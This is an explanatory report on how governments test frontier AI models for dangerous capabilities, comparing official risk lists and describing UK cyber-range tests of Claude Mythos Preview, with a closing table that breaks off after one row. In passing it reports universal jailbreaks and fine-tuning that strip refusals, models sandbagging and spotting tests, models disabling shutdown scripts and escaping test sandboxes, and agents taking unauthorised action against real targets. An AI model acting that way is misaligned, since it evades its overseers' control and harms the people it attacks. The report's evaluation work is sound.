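# Which capabilities of the most advanced AI models governments are trying to assess, and how they could share the evidence

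## What is meant by the capabilities of the most advanced AI models

The most advanced AI models, which officials usually call frontier models, are general-purpose systems, and most are large language models. They can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and, when connected to tools such as a web browser, carry out long tasks on their own. A capability here means what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well. Governments worry about capabilities that would enable severe harm. The same ability that helps a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a pathogen, and since 2023 governments have been trying to find out how much the models could help with such misuse.

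An official who advises on a new model before its release has a fairly narrow question: could the model help people cause a disaster that they now lack the skill or staff to cause? The developer knows the model best, but it also needs investors, and a reputation for powerful models helps attract them. In the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a 2023 discussion paper and not a policy statement, government scientists warned that such incentives very probably influence what people in the industry say in public and to officials in private.

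Ordinary benchmarks have a different defect. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score a model, and the best-known ones measure general skill at coding, mathematics or exams. A model can earn part of its score by remembering text it was trained on. *Frontier AI*, another discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, by the UK government, cites evidence that models do worse on questions reworded to differ from their training text. Even when memory plays no part, officials can't infer practical ability from the score, because a model that passes a graduate biology exam may be unable to tell a beginner why their cell cultures keep dying.

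### Which models are the "most advanced"

For the summit, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. Under this definition, a model can drop out of the category when a better one appears, even though its own abilities haven't changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, used external data to estimate that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run them. A government that monitors only frontier models in this sense may therefore stop looking at a dangerous ability at about the time when anyone can download a model that has it.

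The European Union's AI Act uses a second method, based on computing power. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can work out a model's total before anyone tests the model. But the threshold is fixed, while training runs keep growing. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of a voluntary code of practice that covers the most advanced models. They wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned in 2025 that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

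The United States defines the most advanced models by their test results. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". This definition comes closest to what officials care about, but it would exclude a model with exceptional skill in biology and middling skill in hacking.

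### Three meanings of "potential"

People often speak of these models' potential capabilities, and "potential" can mean three different things. Testing can establish two of them, but the third has to be forecast. For example, the developer of a hypothetical model called Larch has finished training it but has not yet released it. Testers give Larch a hundred hacking exercises and a plain instruction to solve them, and it solves 20.

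The testers then spend two weeks on the set-up. They rewrite the instructions, give Larch better software tools and let it work for longer. Larch now solves 30 tasks, including ten that it was already capable of solving but had missed. Specialists call this work elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. Larch's numbers are made up, but they resemble a real case. The UK AI Security Institute put two weeks of concentrated work into the tools and instructions around one leading model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also needed only about 13% of the plain set-up's text-processing budget to reach a 25% success rate. Such gains are cheap compared with training a model, as the UK government observed in *Frontier AI*, so a wide range of people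 can obtain them after release, including people the developer would rather not help.

Before the launch, the company trains Larch to refuse hacking requests and adds a filter that blocks suspicious answers. These are safeguards, measures meant to stop users from drawing on a dangerous capability. A journalist who tries the released version sees it solve no hacking tasks, but anyone who gets past the safeguards can still use the ability. The UK AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that works across many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. An attacker with an open-weight model hardly needs a jailbreak, because cheap further training removes the refusals.

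"Potential capabilities" can also mean what models that do not exist yet might be able to do. Larch fails every exercise that would take a human expert a week, but a successor with ten times the computing power might complete some of them. The UK government's Annex A uses the phrase in roughly this sense, in a passage on how hard it is for outsiders to monitor models still in development. The UK AI Security Institute measured cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them. It estimated that the length of task a model could complete half the time had doubled at least every eight months or so, from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. If Larch can manage one-hour tasks, that pace would bring a model to tasks that take a full working day in about two years. The institute declined to present its trends as a forecast, and it was probably right. Average performance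 rises fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data, but in 2023 the UK government concluded that nobody could reliably say in advance which specific new abilities a larger model would have. Companies that sign the EU code nevertheless commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached. They may give the estimate as a range or a probability distribution.

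### What one test result can and cannot support

Suppose testers switch off Larch's safeguards, use good methods to draw out its abilities, and find that it solves 30 of the hundred exercises, including two that normally require a professional with ten years' experience.

Larch can do at least this much under these conditions. The figure is a minimum because another two weeks of work on the set-up might raise it again.

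The result doesn't measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do without being asked, because here someone asked it to act. Evidence of propensity has to come from situations in which the model has the opportunity to act but no instruction to do so. The UK AI Security Institute's work on self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, shows how much capability and propensity can differ. On 11 simplified tasks that represent parts of the process, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Over the same period, the institute saw no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. Both findings are about models from 2025 and earlier, and the second could change with any new release.

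The result also doesn't show how well Larch's safeguards work, because the testers had switched them off. To assess safeguards, testers attack them and record how much effort it takes to break them. In two tests six months apart, the UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes of expert time to break one system's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break another's. The institute found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with differences in capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

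Risk is the furthest from the test score because it combines the probability of harm with its severity, and both depend on the world around the model. *Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act states that systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and its reach. A score of thirty exercises out of a hundred implies more risk if anyone with a credit card can use Larch than if only five banks' security teams can, and less risk if criminals can already buy a tool that does the same job. This last comparison is called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the means they already have. In one UK AI Security Institute study, people without a scientific background used either a frontier model or only the internet to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with the model (confidence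 interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that a little over half of the model group had.

So the developer may maintain that Larch is safe to release with its safeguards, a government tester may report that Larch has a dangerous capability, and both may be correct. If someone steals the model's parameters, the two claims can no longer both be correct, because the thief gets the capability without the safeguards.

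### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Testers start by describing the harm, and the more exact the description, the better the test. For Larch, they might describe a gang of five people with some programming experience who lock the patient records of a regional hospital network and demand a ransom. They then list the steps the gang would have to complete: get into the network, gain an administrator's rights, spread from machine to machine, disable the backups, and stay unnoticed throughout. A model's help matters most at the steps where such gangs usually fail.

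Evaluators cannot run the test on a real hospital, so they need a substitute task for each step. Some tasks are small puzzles in which the model must find a hidden piece of text in a badly protected program. Cyber ranges, which are networks of computers built to resemble a target, are more demanding. One of the UK AI Security Institute's ranges has nine hidden pieces of text along the route of an attack. The institute reported on the first three in 2025, when models increasingly found the easiest but seldom found the other two. In biology, models write laboratory protocols, which graders score out of ten. A score below five means that an essential component is missing. The institute then had some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory to check whether the scores reflected how well the protocols worked.

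The next step is elicitation, and it is hard to decide how much is enough. The European Commission's code sets a sensible minimum, which is as much as the people in the scenario could manage themselves. If the imagined gang could spend a month improving Larch's tools, a tester who spends only an afternoon on them hasn't measured what the gang could get Larch to do.

Testers also need a human baseline, because raw scores mislead without one. On the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%. The best models beat that by up to 60%, which works out at about 61% of the marks, a score that would look mediocre without the human comparison.

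Finally, a capability threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which stronger precautions are due. Larch's might be completing the whole hospital range, unaided, in at least one attempt out of ten. Fixing the threshold early matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to raise it. Under the European Commission's code, developers set these levels themselves, but the levels must be measurable and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Developers must also leave a safety margin in case their testers failed to bring out the model's full ability.

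The least reliable link is probably the one between the steps and the tasks. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that success on its simplified self-replication tasks does not guarantee success in a real setting, where a model would have to perform many actions in sequence undetected. It is at least as worrying that a model may fail a task it is able to do, either because testers elicited its abilities poorly or because it underperformed on purpose, which some models can do when told to. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an expert review of the research, says that some models can also tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently. A pass on a realistic task is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. According to IISD's summary, the same expert review treats capability evaluations as one practice to combine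 with others, including the reporting of real incidents.

### Who runs the tests

Developers test their models first and have the most access, including to training data, unfinished versions, and versions that don't refuse requests. The drawback is that they are evaluating their own models.

Government testing institutes can offset that. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems for cyber, chemical and biological abilities, autonomy, safeguards and effects on society. It has no regulations to enforce, so its influence depends on its expertise and the access companies give it. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes voluntary agreements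 under which CAISI tests major developers' models before release, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. This practice began under the Biden administration. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They may decline, because the White House ruled out reading that section of the order as authority for compulsory licensing.

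Independent evaluators make up the rest. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. The British institute borrowed its method for measuring task length. Under the European Commission's code, an evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Unless a model is no riskier than ones already assessed, companies that sign the code commit to giving an adequate number of such evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate over what the evaluators publish, and they may delay publication for no more than 30 business days, unless the findings would materially increase the danger.

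## Which capabilities official texts name

Every dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a description of a harm that someone has chosen. Governments have published several lists of the dangers they see in frontier models, and the lists only partly overlap. None of the following five dangers appears by name in all five of the official texts compared here, which date from 2023 to 2026: cyber-attack; biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems; and manipulation.

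### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published as host. New Zealand endorsed it a year later. The declaration creates no legal duties and uses verbs such as "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage".

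The declaration's passage on frontier models covers deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning models that act in ways their makers didn't want. The countries were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and disinformation that frontier systems could amplify. But cybersecurity and biotechnology are fields, and a tester needs a specific ability to measure. An official could not have worked out from the declaration alone whether to test a model on finding software flaws or on writing convincing phishing emails. The word "weapon" doesn't appear. Where the countries mentioned a capability to manipulate, they meant manipulating content, such as doctoring video, which is a different danger from a chatbot that talks people into things.

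The declaration's wording is probably loose because both the United States and China had to endorse it. The countries themselves gave a better reason, which was that nobody fully understood these capabilities and so nobody could predict them well. They agreed that the models' capabilities could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether or not anyone intended it. The declaration is therefore about capability, with harm as the reason to care. It addresses propensity only in the phrase about control.

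Six months later, ministers meeting in South Korea were far more exact. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), a count that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* confirms. China did not endorse it, and neither did Brazil or Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text. Mexico and New Zealand were new endorsers. The Seoul wording therefore can't be cited as common ground between the US and China. Like the Bletchley text, the statement is not binding.

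The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. This wording is close to a specification for a test, because it defines both the user (a group without a state's laboratories) and what to measure (the help the model adds). It doesn't cover a model that speeds up a government's own weapons programme. It also omits radiological and nuclear weapons, although the ministers cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which deals with nuclear weapons too.

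The other severe risk the ministers named is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by circumventing safeguards, using manipulation and deception, or copying or adapting itself without explicit human approval. A terrorist who asks for help with a weapon supplies the intention, so the model needs only the skill. But a model could evade oversight without being asked, so testers have to assess its propensity to try as well as its capability. The passage lists manipulation only as something a model might do to its overseers, and doesn't mention mass persuasion.

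The AI Seoul Summit statement does not name cyber-attack as a capability. It mentions only attacks on models, in a passage about how well safeguards hold up. Twenty-five of the countries behind the statement had named cybersecurity at Bletchley half a year earlier, so they were probably still worried about it. But a government that based its test plan on the Seoul statement alone would not have tested the imaginary model Larch on any hacking exercises.

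The ministers also planned to define dangerous capabilities and the thresholds at which risks become severe, with proposals due before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris declaration of February 2025 contained no thresholds, and the US and the UK declined to sign it.

### The European code

In July 2025 the European Commission published the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies, rather than governments, sign the code, and signing is voluntary. But the AI Act behind it is law, and a developer of a model with systemic risk that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets its duties under the Act. The Act also gives the EU powers to demand information from developers. This legal backing makes the chapter the closest of the five texts to a binding list.

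The code requires every signatory to assess four risks. The first is that a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including by lowering the barriers for people who could not otherwise manage them. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at individuals who make high-stakes decisions.

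The code separately lists the sources of these risks. One list gives capabilities, such as evading human oversight, planning over long periods and automating AI research and development. Another gives propensities, such as a tendency to seek power or to resist changes to the model's goals. This separation is useful because nobody can test directly for a harm like "loss of control", since it would be too late to test once the harm had happened. Testers can, however, check whether a model can get round a monitoring system and, in a separate experiment, whether it does so unprompted.

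The separation also explains why automated AI research isn't one of the four specified risks. It appears in the list of capabilities and again in the definition of loss of control, as one of the ways control could be lost. The drafters evidently saw it as a route to harm. Faster research doesn't itself injure anyone, and the worry is about what it produces.

Signatories must also look beyond the four for other systemic risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might turn these requirements into procedure. It is a template for an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the chapter.

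### China's framework

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has by far the longest list. TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and released it on September 14, 2026, according to Xinhua's launch notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits the Chinese government, which is imprecise but not unreasonable. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis of the previous edition, argued that the regulator maintains its influence through the committee's annual updates.

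The framework is guidance rather than law. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on the state broadcaster, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, even though companies have no duty to follow it. Some of it may become binding. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, Chinese officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

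The committee sorts risks by where they arise: in the technology itself, in its application, or in its wider effects on society. Capabilities in the sense of this report appear throughout this scheme. The committee covers cyber-attack thoroughly. It describes how attackers with little technical skill can run complex operations by typing instructions in ordinary language, and how defensive tools based on fixed rules and known samples fail against attacks that adapt. It also describes an agent with a legitimate task that forms the intention to attack on its own and breaks into a system to finish the job. The committee therefore includes both misuse of a capability and an unprompted propensity under one heading, in more detail than the Bletchley countries gave with the single word "cybersecurity".

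The treatment of loss of control has changed the most between editions. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the wording. In 2024 the committee wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that would obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power. In 2025 version 2.0 added a sudden leap in intelligence as the trigger, and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Version 3.0 keeps the principle but treats part of that future scenario as a fault to fix in present models. Its list of their ordinary defects includes, a few lines below made-up answers, behaviour such as taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding real ability and refusing users' instructions.

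The committee supports this with cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately did worse after noticing a test, or broke out of an isolated test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The passage attributes these cases to industry reports and describes no tests by the committee itself. It is good evidence that Chinese officials take such behavior seriously, but rather weak evidence of how often it happens.

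Version 2.0 had already refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) read that edition as a comprehensive statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. The main structural change in version 3.0 is that agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots, each get their own category. Wen told CCTV News that this is because what an agent does online can now affect the physical world.

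The preface contains the clearest reference to automated AI research. The committee sees AI beginning to optimise itself and improve recursively, with each version helping to make the next, and calls for vigilance in case people can no longer predict or control the speed and direction of progress. The framework mentions manipulation in connection with care and companion robots, since users could become emotionally dependent on them. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, says the framework also covers cognitive warfare and threats to ideological security and cultural diversity.

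Version 2.0 named the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. OhmyNews reports that 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks that preoccupy Americans, so it very probably still names this one, though a commentator's summary is weaker evidence than the text itself.

Under the safety of computing facilities, the committee lists countries that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off others' supply of chips and software. This entry is unrelated to what any model can do, and an American delegation seems very unlikely to agree to it.

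### The American order

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, names only advanced cyber capabilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. The order binds federal agencies but not developers, who may decline to have their models reviewed.

Its wording covers models based only on what they can do, regardless of what they tend to do or how good their safeguards are. The rule is simple, but outsiders can't see how officials apply it because the measuring process is classified. A covered model might be one that finds software flaws faster than a professional does, or one that completes an entire intrusion unaided, and these are very different levels of capability. It's unclear whether the government has since published any part of its criteria.

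In the same month, the US went beyond voluntary reviews and used export controls to temporarily bar foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* interprets this as a sign that the US government doesn't want models with powerful hacking abilities to reach its adversaries, although the ban also affected close allies in Europe. The ban may make developers less sure that they can refuse a voluntary review.

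The narrowness belongs to this one text, since CAISI's agreements with developers extend to biological and chemical dangers.

### The five lists compared

In the table, "named" means that the text uses a term for the danger itself, "implied" means that a reader has to infer the danger from broader wording, and "absent" means that the text neither names nor implies it.

| Text | Cyber-attack | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation |
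|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | named | implied (biotechnology only) | named | absent | implied (content and disinformation) |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | absent | named (chemical and biological) | named | absent | implied (as a way to evade oversight) |
| EU code, safety and security chapter, 2025 | named | named | named | named (as a source of risk) | named |
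| China's Framework 3.0, 2026 | named | named in version 2.0, probably kept | named | named (as self-improvement) | named |
| US executive order, 2026 | named | absent | absent | absent | absent |

Some of these marks are judgement calls. "Cybersecurity" counts as naming cyber-attack because it means defending against attackers, whereas most biotechnology is unrelated to weapons. A stricter reader could mark China's entry on AI research as implied, since a model that improves itself is only one form of automated research.

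The gaps have more to do with who wrote each text than with what they feared. Diplomats at Bletchley needed words that 28 countries could accept. The European code needed definitions because a handful of companies would have to run the tests. China's committee covers everything from training data to care robots because its framework is meant to guide a whole industry. The American order instructs security agencies about a danger they already work on. An empty cell is therefore weak evidence that a government is indifferent to a danger. It still has practical effects, because a testing institute that has to justify its budget can more easily get money for a danger that its government has put in writing.

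Some of the remaining differences between the texts depend on when they were written. Automated AI research appears only in texts from 2025 and 2026. Loss of control has appeared from the start, but the wording has changed from "issues of control" to specific acts that a tester can look for, such as disabling a shutdown script.

The American and Chinese texts also use common terms while differing on what counts as a danger. According to a commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, Americans worry that the technology will escape human control, while China worries that it will escape the order of state and society. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told Outlook India that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. The table supports Tse's view on the severe dangers, but everything else in the Chinese text fits the OhmyNews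 description.

### Whether severe harms should come first

Four of the five texts put rare and severe dangers near the top, and the Chinese one discusses them at length. One reason to give these dangers priority is that they can cross borders. Brazil can regulate a domestic bank that uses a biased model to refuse loans, but it can do little about a model released abroad that helps someone there make a pathogen, which may well reach Brazil. The Bletchley countries made a similar argument when they wrote that many AI risks are inherently international and best addressed through cooperation.

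The severity of the harm also matters. A government can observe unfair loan decisions, compensate the victims and correct the rule. An epidemic or an attack that shuts down a power grid does much of its damage before anyone has learned from it. Because only a few companies build the strongest models, tests at a few sites could cover much of the danger. In chemistry and biology, governments can also build on existing treaties, two of which the ministers in Seoul cited.

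The other camp doesn't dispute any of this, but objects to how officials divide their attention. The Bletchley text mentions fairness, privacy and bias near the beginning and welcomes other people's work on them, then devotes its agenda to frontier AI. Officials have a limited number of skilled testers, and one who spends a month on virology protocols can't spend it checking whether a benefits system wrongly cuts people off. On this view, the harms AI does now, mostly to people who have no part in these discussions, get less attention than harms that may never occur.

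The evidence for crowding out is patchier than the complaint suggests. An analysis quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* drew on interviews with evaluators and found that current practice suits companies better than regulators or the public. However, it describes a commercial mechanism, in which companies test for performance and embarrassing failures ahead of problems that might matter more to society. That incentive may favour testing for some severe dangers, since a model that helped with a nerve agent would badly embarrass its developer, but it applies equally to a chatbot that insults a customer. The finding is a reason not to let companies choose the tests, though it offers little guidance on which list governments should choose.

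The February 2026 summit in New Delhi is better evidence, at least of what many governments want to discuss. India, the first developing country to host a summit in the series, called it the AI Impact Summit, whereas Bletchley had been the AI Safety Summit. India organised the event around "people, planet and progress" and set up seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, and others with skills, social inclusion, and access to the computing power and data that most countries lack. For a government whose hospitals have no AI tools, the greatest danger may well be never getting them.

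The ministers in Seoul had already hinted at this when they promised to help close the digital divide between countries and asked for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. A safeguard that works in English but fails in Swahili harms Swahili speakers now, and it also lets anyone with a translation program get at a dangerous capability.

Defenders of the severe-harms list can fairly reply to New Delhi that rich countries didn't force the concern with catastrophe on everyone else, since Kenya, Nigeria, India, Indonesia and Rwanda all endorsed both the Bletchley and the Seoul texts. Poor countries would also suffer badly from the events on the list, because they have fewer intensive-care beds and fewer people to rebuild a hospital network after an attack. One could also ask whether the New Delhi summit, with one working group in seven on safety, let development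 crowd out catastrophe. Its agenda shows that the two subjects compete for ministers' time, but not which of them was getting too much.

Much of the disagreement would go away if governments kept two lists: one of capabilities, so testers know what to look for in a model before release, and one of uses, so regulators know where to watch it afterwards. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists ten "high-impact" areas of use, including hiring, lending, healthcare and transport. OhmyNews objects that rules drawn up by area can't govern agents that move between areas, and reports only about ten requests so far to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact. Both points are reasons to add a capability list, but not to drop the list of uses. The critics do have a point about resources, since money and testers' time spent on one list can't be spent on the other, and better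 drafting won't change that.

Some of the suspicion is more about power than poverty. Business Standard reports that, days before the framework came out, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the US of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology and criticised Anthropic for keeping its strongest models from China. A list of dangerous capabilities is also a list of reasons to refuse access, and officials who write one should expect others to read it that way.

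### The case against rules made for AI

The Trump administration has pressed a different objection, that governments should avoid rules made specially for AI, whatever the harm. It took this objection to a meeting of ministers from the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on September 1 and 2, 2026. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) reported on the opening day that the US was urging members to create no new rules for the technology. By the end, all members, including China and Russia, had endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which the G20's leaders are due to adopt formally in December.

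The principles are milder than the opening pitch. According to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*, they say governments should apply "existing sector-specific regulatory approaches" where appropriate and keep new regulation for matters those approaches can't address. Governments should also avoid setting up new AI regulators, work more closely with companies to vet new technologies, and consider what is lost when a useful product is delayed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) that the principles could apply to any new technology under any legal system.

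A decent argument for this is that fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, and that a medical device regulator knows more about hospitals than a new AI agency would. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further. He told reporters in Chapel Hill that because the technology is still taking shape, governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave theoretical harm alone. He said companies should be responsible for making their products safe.

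Huang's advice works well for frequent, limited harms, where a regulator can learn from the first hundred cases. It fails for the dangers in the table, such as a model-assisted epidemic, because governments want to prevent even the first case. Cyber-attacks are also no longer theoretical. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technology sovereignty, said she was eager to see more innovation, but she pointed to the recent spate of attacks by rogue AI models and called for governments to prepare for such risks together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also spoke of a need for international standards and oversight, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Business Standard counts Altman among the supporters of the hands-off approach, but he may well want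 both few rules at home and common standards for the most dangerous models.

The sectoral approach also has a structural problem, because a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector. The same hacking ability threatens banks, hospitals and power stations, but each of their regulators encounters it only in its own field, after release, and none has the access or staff to test the model beforehand. The phrase about matters that existing rules can't address should cover this problem, if it covers anything. On that reading, the principles allow nearly everything a testing institute does, and the call for governments and companies to vet technologies together comes close to recommending it.

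The members' conduct suggests that they read the principles loosely. Three months earlier, the US had issued an order specifically about the hacking abilities of frontier models. China endorsed the principles on September 2 and published its framework twelve days later, while its officials were working on a mandatory standard for agents. Between those dates, a Chinese state-run news portal carried a commentary, *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), whose headline accuses the US of hiding selfish calculations in the Carolina Principles.

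## Cyber-attack: the government tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Four of the five official texts name cyber-attack, and governments have published unusually specific results from testing named models for it. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic thought the model's hacking abilities were too powerful for a general release, so it released the model only to a small group of organisations.

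### What the testers measure

An attack on a company's network involves three kinds of work. The attackers find a flaw in some software, such as a line of code that lets them corrupt the computer's memory. They then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. From there they move through the network until they control the machines or data they want. A model can be good at one of these and mediocre at another. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, warns readers not to conflate finding flaws with exploiting them, because the evidence of a leap in capability is much stronger for exploiting.

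The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests individual skills with capture-the-flag challenges, the hidden-text puzzles described earlier. In 2023 the best models were completing AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

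Puzzles like these leave out the hardest part of a real operation, stringing together dozens of actions over hours or days. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, the simulated networks described earlier. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a mock company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from a first look around to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts inside the network, as though someone had already broken in, and works alone until it finishes or uses up 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

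Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, meaning a version of the same model saved later in its development. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reported that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had failed on "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

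Epoch AI identifies the newer checkpoint as the one Anthropic gave its partners on April 7. If so, the score reported in the news in April, 3 out of 10, came from a weaker model than the one in use.

### What the range leaves out

"The Last Ones" lacks the defences of a well-run company: people watching the network, software that detects intruders, and alarms. A model therefore loses no points for mistakes that would set off a dozen alerts elsewhere. The builders also included a working attack route, whereas a real network may not have one.

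For the imaginary gang that wanted to lock a hospital's records, the range covers the middle of the job. It skips the break-in and doesn't test whether the gang could stay unnoticed. AISI drew a suitably narrow conclusion: Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks by itself, once somebody has given it access and told it to attack. AISI said it could not be sure about well-defended networks. The conclusion is still worrying, because plenty of hospitals, councils and small manufacturers run networks closer to the first kind.

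The testers told the models to attack, so the scores don't measure how likely the models are to attack without being told to. AISI has since disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

By July 2026, several models had finished the range. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which finished once in ten attempts. Four publicly released "closed-weight" models, presumably American, had also finished by then, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time defence, because a test that several models pass most of the time no longer distinguishes between them.

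### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts is a small sample. If a model finishes three, its true success rate (the rate it would show over thousands of attempts) might be 30%, but it might also be a good deal lower or higher. Statisticians express this as a confidence interval. The Wilson interval suits small samples, and for a success share p in n attempts its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

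Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 3 successes in 10, p is 0.3 and the first part comes to 0.3 + 0.192, or 0.492. The part after the ± sign is 0.343, and the divisor is 1.384. The interval therefore runs from 0.149 ÷ 1.384 to 0.835 ÷ 1.384, or from about 11% to 60%. The same sum for the other published results gives:

| Model on "The Last Ones" | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true rate | Average steps out of 32 |
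|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% | 16 |
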